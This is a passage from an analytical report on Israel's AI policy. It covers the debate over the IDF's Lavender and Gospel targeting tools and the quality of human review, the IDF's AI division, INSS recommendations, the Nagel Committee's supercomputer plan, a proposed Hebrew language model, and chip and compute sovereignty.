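Human Rights Watch described Lavender very differently in September 2024. It concluded that the software scores Gaza residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and that officers choose the score above which someone can become a target. Its technical evidence comes partly from a February 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of AI about a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

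The method in that talk, *positive unlabeled learning*, starts with people the army already suspects. The software finds patterns in their data and searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, gives possible warning signs, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or often changing phones and addresses. In a war, many civilians change phones and addresses because they have lost their homes, so this sign could make a displaced family look suspicious.

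The journalists' sources also disputed the quality of the human checks, telling +972 that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and sometimes approved a name in 20 seconds. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia writes that +972 also reported that the IDF tolerated an error rate of about 10 percent. At that rate, a list of 10,000 people would contain about 1,000 mistakes for the later checks to catch.

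Schmitt and Human Rights Watch reach different conclusions, but both treat the systems as decision support rather than autonomous weapons, and both think soldiers must verify a target before attacking it. Schmitt finds nothing inherently unlawful in either system. He argues that they can help an army obey the law by bringing together information that a tired analyst might miss, and that failing to use them could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. He answers the 20-second claim by noting that checking Lavender's output is only one of several steps.

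But Schmitt acknowledges that he had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used the systems. His analysis covers their use in principle and holds only if the IDF actually carries out the later steps. He would find it "especially troubling" if soldiers accepted the output without proper checks. Human Rights Watch says that resulting attacks on civilians could amount to war crimes.

Schmitt and Human Rights Watch disagree more deeply about whether anyone can check the output properly. Schmitt thinks an analyst can go back to the raw intelligence. Human Rights Watch argues that people cannot trace how a machine-learning system reached its result, and that they tend to trust the result even when other information contradicts it. The organization also doubts the quality of the IDF's data. In May 2024 it found material that the army had apparently put online by mistake, with population figures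 that matched a ten-year-old census of Gaza. But that material seems to belong to a system for monitoring evacuations, so it is not direct evidence about Lavender.

Schmitt expects the time saved by the software to let analysts examine each target more thoroughly. But according to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that such tools produced as many targets in days as the army used to produce in a year. Unless the number of reviewers grew at a similar rate, each target probably received less attention.

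Sylvia likewise concludes that the IDF used AI to find more targets faster, not to choose them more carefully. The evidence is partly circumstantial and includes the very large number of strikes and the lack of any sign that the army used the results of past strikes to correct its models. Sylvia concedes that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems. The IDF could narrow the disagreement by publishing how often analysts reject a recommendation and how often an approved one later proves wrong.

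### The IDF's AI division and the 2026 Iran campaign

The IDF created a division to coordinate its AI work three months before Lorber called for systematic integration. The division brought together several computing units, an AI centre and a software school, according to CTech's *From drones to warnings*. This partly addresses the complaint at the 2023 conference that different organisations were building similar systems separately. CTech attributes the division to lessons from the June 2025 operation against Iran, while The Jerusalem Post calls it a response to the failure of October 2023.

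The division belongs to the directorate for computing and cyber defence. It has its own reserve unit, with about 100 places at first, to bring in experts from technology companies. One early project, Osnat, writes scenarios for headquarters exercises, and another is supposed to make procurement cheaper and faster.

During the 2026 campaign against Iran, a senior officer described several systems to Israeli reporters. One, called Rom, uses radar and other sensors to detect hostile drones and alert troops. Another predicts where debris from intercepted missiles may fall, so that the authorities can target warnings more precisely and alert fewer people. The air force also used AI to plan missions and coordinate hundreds of operations at once, which would once have required large teams. The officer said AI alerts had prevented damage in at least two cases and that the IDF does not let AI make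 life-and-death decisions by itself.

These claims come from one anonymous officer, and the examples are easier to defend than Gospel or Lavender, because a false drone alert wastes time but a false name on a target list can get a family killed. In CTech's account, the officer did not mention any system that recommends people or buildings for attack.

The IDF has therefore begun to do what Lorber advised, but the work is incomplete. A lieutenant colonel in the division told the Israeli news site Walla, in an interview that The Jerusalem Post carried, that there was still "enormous room" for AI to grow, especially in command and control, the area Lorber lists first.

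Better integration may not be enough to keep Israel ahead. On 2 December 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said AI was letting Israel's enemies narrow technology gaps that Israel had taken decades to create, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*. He spoke of new branches for AI, robotics and space, but also said that Israel needed "both a large and smart military". That position is closer to the view of the commentators Gat criticised than to the hope that quality can make up for small numbers.

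## Advice on Israel's national AI policy

An army that relies on AI also relies on the country's universities, companies, data centres and power stations, so INSS authors have advised the government on civilian AI policy too. Their early work was mostly about how to organise the field. Since 2025 they have written more about how much computing capacity Israel needs and who should control it.

### Antebi's memorandum

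*Artificial Intelligence and Policy*, an INSS review by Inbar Dolinko and Liran Antebi, reported that Israel had about a thousand AI start-ups in 2018 but fairly little research on AI policy at the start of 2020. It also criticised the United Nations for dealing almost exclusively with autonomous weapons when AI raised much broader problems. With the help of a committee of experts, INSS was then preparing a longer study, which became Memorandum 207.

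In the English edition, Antebi (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, sorted the country's difficulties into four classes:

- **Technical:** data is scarce, civilian software is hard to adapt to military use, and nobody can fully explain the results of a "black box" system.
- **Organisational:** AI needs its own budgets and skilled people, and Israel is a small country.
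- **Use:** systems may work faster than people can follow, fail in unfamiliar surroundings or repeat the biases in their data.
- **Security and political:** states are racing each other, arms control is weak, enemies can attack the systems a country depends on, and lost jobs or extreme inequality could destabilise society.

Antebi ended with about forty recommendations and considered infrastructure and skilled people the most urgent needs. Under these recommendations, Israel would write a national AI strategy, create a body to manage it and run a multi-year programme like the one it had for cyber technology. The state would pay for shared hardware, cloud services and internet connections for the security organisations, which cannot put classified information on commercial systems. It would also develop Hebrew language processing, such as speech-to-text software, because the security establishment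 works in Hebrew.

Antebi also wanted organisations to set AI standards and supervise safety, and a code of ethics for the security establishment, particularly for teams of people and machines. Antebi recommended that Israel decide which systems must remain under human supervision and control, and that research favour AI that helps people over AI that replaces them until the technology had proved reliable. Antebi had concluded from the UN weapons talks that international law was unlikely to catch up with AI in time, which makes a country's own rules more important.

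The list of supervised systems was a good idea, but Antebi did not say what should be on it or how thorough the supervision should be. A list that only required human approval would not have settled the later dispute over Gospel and Lavender, in which the IDF and its critics agreed that a person approved each target but disagreed about how carefully.

One chapter deals with *general AI*, a machine that could think and act much as a person does. Antebi described two tests for it: holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one, and doing a wide range of important jobs. She reported that researchers disagreed about whether such a machine was possible. The obstacles she named were that nobody had an agreed definition or measure, that scientists did not understand how people learn and generalise, and that computers were not powerful enough. She also warned that a race between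 the United States and China could lead developers to neglect safety, that a small group could abuse the technology, and that people might be unable to control it.

The point about computing power has held up well, but the one about the brain has not, since developers built today's language models without first explaining how people learn. The chapter's larger weakness is that none of the forty recommendations deals specifically with general AI, even though Antebi expected it to change the global balance of power.

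### What the government did

Israel still had no long-term AI strategy and no body in overall charge in 2024, according to the State Comptroller's audit of national preparedness, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The government had approved about one billion shekels in two phases, a fifth of what an official committee had recommended. By the end of 2023, agencies had signed agreements for only 40 percent of the first phase's budget and 11 percent of the part for supercomputing.

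Language processing did better, at 76 percent, partly because the defence research directorate signed a 37 million shekel agreement for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on 31 December 2023, the final day of the first phase. The government had also not approved the principles on AI regulation and ethics that two ministries had drafted. On human supervision, the IDF has said that people make life-and-death decisions, which is much less specific than the list Antebi proposed.

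The government met two of Antebi's main recommendations about five years after she made them. It created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office around the start of 2026, according to JNS's *Israel aims to lead next phase of AI revolution, PMO official says*. On 16 June it approved a national programme covering computing, research, training and the labour market, as reported in Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026).

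There is little reason to credit the memorandum with either step. The prime minister had ordered work on a national plan in 2018, and two official committees published proposals in 2020. Antebi's recommendations were much the same as those of the government's own advisers, and the government was slow to follow any of them.

### The Nagel Committee and the rankings

In August 2025 the Nagel Committee proposed spending 25 billion shekels over five years. Sobelman and Genkin welcomed its conclusion that Israel was not where it should be, which they called the first official admission that the existing programme had failed. But they objected that the committee's most prominent goals were status symbols. The committee wanted Israel to reach the top five of the Global AI Index, published by the British company Tortoise Media, and to climb about ten places in an index of government readiness by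 the consultancy Oxford Insights.

Such an index averages many small, related measurements into a score for each topic, then averages the topic scores into a final score. Some measurements are public statistics, such as internet access or the number of supercomputers. Others are the compilers' own judgements, particularly about government policy. The final score therefore depends on what the compilers measure, how they put different measurements on a common scale and how much weight they give each one.

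Tortoise gives a lot of weight to technical output, including the number of AI models a country has produced, the number of people who claim AI skills on LinkedIn and the popularity of its projects on code-sharing sites. Online popularity is easy to manipulate. Sobelman and Genkin write that the ranking does not adjust for population or the size of the economy, so a small country will keep falling unless it spends far out of proportion to its size.

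Sobelman and Genkin's best evidence is a mistake made by two of the indexes. In December 2023 two Israeli ministries published the document on regulation and ethics that the government never approved. Oxford Insights and Stanford University, which publishes a third index, took it for an official national policy and gave Israel a higher score, but Tortoise did not. According to Sobelman and Genkin, this error explains all of Israel's apparent improvement in the Oxford and Stanford rankings in 2024. By then Israel had passed the committee's target in the Oxford index without any new policy.

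Later rankings support part of this critique. Israel rose from ninth to seventh in the Tortoise index in 2025, and from 32nd to 14th in the index's section on government strategy, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026). The authority partly credits the new directorate and a government promise to invest more. If so, Israel's ranking rose partly because of plans that had not yet produced anything. But the rise counts against the prediction that Israel would keep falling without enormous spending.

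Rankings can help identify weaknesses. The comptroller used the Tortoise data for 2024 to show that Israel was strong in research and skilled people but ranked only 26th in infrastructure and 65th in operating environment. Sobelman and Genkin accept this use and object only to making the rank itself a goal.

### The 60,000-processor computer

The Nagel Committee's plan put 18 of its 25 billion shekels toward one state-owned supercomputer, which was to have about 60,000 processors by the end of 2029. Another two billion was for developing researchers and bringing experts home, and one billion was for training in high schools and the IDF, according to The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*.

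Sobelman and Genkin objected to the purchase partly because the machine would age quickly. They estimated that it would rank about 20th among the world's AI supercomputers in 2027 and that 18 billion shekels would not keep it there beyond 2028. An official committee had priced a computer of similar rank at about one billion shekels only five years earlier. The state also buys slowly, as the 11 percent spent on supercomputing shows, and processors lose much of their relative value during a long tender.

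They also doubted that the computer suited the committee's goals. Training a large model takes enormous computing capacity, but running a finished one, called *inference*, takes much less. Most of the goals, such as more efficient public services, require inference. Private companies train nearly all the largest models, and universities have produced only a handful this decade. A huge state computer might therefore equip academics for work that industry does better.

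The committee wanted state ownership to protect sensitive data and keep services running in a crisis. Sobelman and Genkin thought Israel could achieve both in other ways. They compared computing to electricity, which a country gets from many power stations rather than one. Universities would run their own AI centre and receive state vouchers to buy extra capacity. A smaller government centre would handle citizens' data. For industry, the state would encourage large American technology companies to build data centres in Israel with local partners, whose staff could keep the centres running if the American companies left. The state would measure success by the total computing power available in Israel.

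This plan suits ordinary use better than a political crisis. Local staff could keep existing processors running for a while, but they could not replace them or force an American company to keep supplying its newest models.

INSS had been calling for more hardware too. INSS (2024) warned in a January memorandum that Israel's reliance on start-ups and defence companies was unsustainable because hardware had become the basis of the whole industry. In 2025 the institute proposed a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. Sobelman and Genkin mention this as an INSS recommendation, but their endnote shows that they wrote the paper proposing it. They do not explain why they changed their minds about a single large machine. They may have been right to do so, but readers would better understand the case for the Nagel computer if they had set out their earlier reasons for wanting one.

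### A national language model

Two weeks before this critique, Sobelman and Genkin had argued that Israel should seriously consider developing its own large language model. Their first reason was bias, which can come from the training text developers choose, most of it in English, and from the hidden instructions operators give chatbots. They cited the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which either repeats the official account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or refuses to discuss it.

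Sobelman and Genkin's other main reason was control of data. Israel's courts had announced a chatbot, based on Google's Gemini model, for about 900 judges, registrars and assistants. They warned that citizens' data might have to leave the country, and estimated that processing was at least 25 percent more expensive than with a dedicated Hebrew model.

Building a leading model from scratch would be extremely expensive. Estimates range from 850 million to just over one billion dollars for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and from six to nine billion for xAI's Grok 4. Such training also needs tens of trillions of words, and that much Hebrew text may not exist. It is cheaper to take an *open model*, which anyone can run on their own computers, and train it further on Hebrew text. DictaLM 2.0 was trained this way on about 50 billion Hebrew words, and it outperformed much larger models in Hebrew. An organisation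 can run it in Israel and keep its data there.

The argument about data is stronger than the argument about bias. Sobelman and Genkin criticise DeepSeek for following a state narrative, but one of the benefits they claim for an Israeli model is that it would support "Israel's national narratives". They do not say who would choose those narratives, or how a judge using the model would recognise a slanted answer. They acknowledge that further training can leave some of the original model's biases in place while adding those of the people who select the Hebrew text.

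The two papers are compatible if the national model is adapted from an open one, which universities, companies or a modest government centre could produce without a 60,000-processor computer. They conflict if Israel tries to build a leading model from scratch, since Sobelman and Genkin argue in the November paper that governments are bad at such projects. That paper also judges an investment by whether its expected value exceeds its cost. The October paper never applies this test, which would require more evidence like the saving on court processing. Its appeal to national identity is also close to the concern with prestige that Sobelman and Genkin criticise in the Nagel Committee.

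One remark in Sobelman and Genkin's October paper, that AI systems were "at least for now" incapable of developing genuinely original ideas, is already out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). If the strongest models can make discoveries, a country loses more when it cannot use them, and a small model that writes good Hebrew would not make up for that loss.

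### From control to access

Hadas Lorber's 2026 papers address this dependence. In February, Lorber (2026) wrote in *Digital Sovereignty* that digital sovereignty requires a state to depend as little as possible on outsiders. She described three stages, in which a state begins as a *user* of foreign services, becomes an *owner* of infrastructure at home and finally becomes a *producer* of core technology, independent "from chip to algorithm". She placed Israel between user and owner.

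Lorber blamed the gap on high costs, uncertain regulation and a shortage of electricity. She recommended that Israel do the following:

- declare data centres, cloud services and important data strategic national assets, with numerical targets and a multi-year investment plan;
- change the rules on finance and corporate governance so that private investors can take part in very large projects;
- give data centres priority in planning the electricity grid;
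- combine government, private and foreign cloud services under clear rules for sensitive data;
- set up a permanent forum of officials, the defence establishment, industry and academics.

The electricity proposal is the most practical of these, because processors cannot run without power. Lorber cites a projection that data centres will need more than 2,000 additional megawatts at peak hours by 2050. But she does not say which other users would have to wait or pay more if data centres had priority.

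In June 2026 the US government showed the risk of depending on foreign models when it ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off foreign users from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to INSS, a paper by Lorber published on 1 July argued that this was part of a wider trend and that governments might use access to models as a policy tool. Even with its own data centres, Israel would have needed a usable alternative model to protect itself from such an order.

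### Should Israel make advanced chips?

In *The Next Battle for Artificial Intelligence*, published later that month, Lorber (2026) considered whether Israel, which is strong in chip design, should also manufacture advanced chips. Her boldest option was a factory run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. She also considered making simpler chips for weapons and industry, specialising in *advanced packaging* (combining several chips in one unit), expanding chip design, signing supply agreements with other countries, and dividing the work with the Gulf states, which have energy, land and capital.

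Lorber points out that a factory on Israeli soil would not guarantee Israel any chips. Its foreign owner would already have promised much of the output to customers, and would have to obey export controls and agreements with its home government. Israel would need a contract that reserved capacity or gave it priority in an emergency. It could also pay in advance for future production, keep stocks of critical parts and seek an agreement with the United States. These protections cost money too, since reserved capacity may stand idle in normal times and stored chips become obsolete.

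A TSMC factory would cost tens of billions of dollars and need a lot of water and electricity. Taiwan has also been reluctant to let its best chip manufacturing move abroad, because other countries' need for its chips gives them a reason to defend it. Lorber answers the worry about missiles by noting that no location is safe. Taiwan faces a threat from China and Japan has earthquakes, while Israel has unusually good air defences. But Israel fought Iran in June 2025 and again in early 2026, so a chip company would probably want more reassurance.

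Lorber recommends that Israel strengthen design and packaging, make specialised chips for critical needs, sign supply agreements and study the factory in detail, but not build it now. This is sensible, though she does not estimate what each option would cost, so a government could not use her paper to choose between them. Her goal has become more modest since February. She now calls it "selective strategic autonomy" and says virtually no country is self-sufficient in chips, which makes the producer stage of her earlier framework look unattainable for Israel.

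### Tokens and the 100,000-processor target

*The Token Economy* (Lorber and Ben-David, August 2026) defines *compute sovereignty* as secure access to computing rather than ownership of everything that produces it. It explains the demand for computing through the *token*, the small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes. Companies usually charge by the token, and Hebrew generally needs more tokens than English to express the same idea, so the same question can cost more in Hebrew. This extra cost is a more practical argument for adapting models to Hebrew than national identity.

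Lorber and Ben-David expect demand for computing to grow even as each token gets cheaper. They cite the *Jevons paradox*, in which total use of a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. Newer models also work through intermediate steps before answering, and an AI agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. Token counts are only a rough measure of computing demand, because a large model needs far more computing per token than a small one.

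Their argument weakens one of Sobelman and Genkin's objections to the Nagel plan. Producing a single answer takes little computing compared with training a model, but a whole country's use of AI agents could take a great deal. Israel may therefore need as many processors as the committee thought, or more, though that doesn't mean the state should own them all in one machine.

The national programme of June 2026 seems to reflect this distinction. It aims to give the Israeli economy access, within five years, to computing power equal to about 100,000 processors, for use by universities, public bodies and industry. This is closer to Sobelman and Genkin's measure of total capacity than to a single state computer. In its resolution, the government also called AI a strategic asset, four months after Lorber asked for similar status for AI infrastructure. INSS may have had some influence, since its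 researchers take part in official discussions. But many governments were using the same language, and neither resemblance shows that officials followed the institute's advice.

The Jerusalem Post reported that the plan the directorate presented in August had no itemised budget and gave no cost for the processors. The Nagel Committee put the price at about 300,000 shekels per processor, including maintenance, so 100,000 processors would cost about 30 billion shekels. Prices may fall, though, and private companies could pay for many of the processors. The directorate hoped to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, and three had agreed to come.

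In November the directorate launched an institute to work on nine national challenges, including health, ageing and education, with five missions to complete within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). The directorate's head, Erez Askal, warned that Israel could lose its sovereignty to foreign companies and needed its own AI capabilities and data centres, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. Lorber had been arguing much the same since February.
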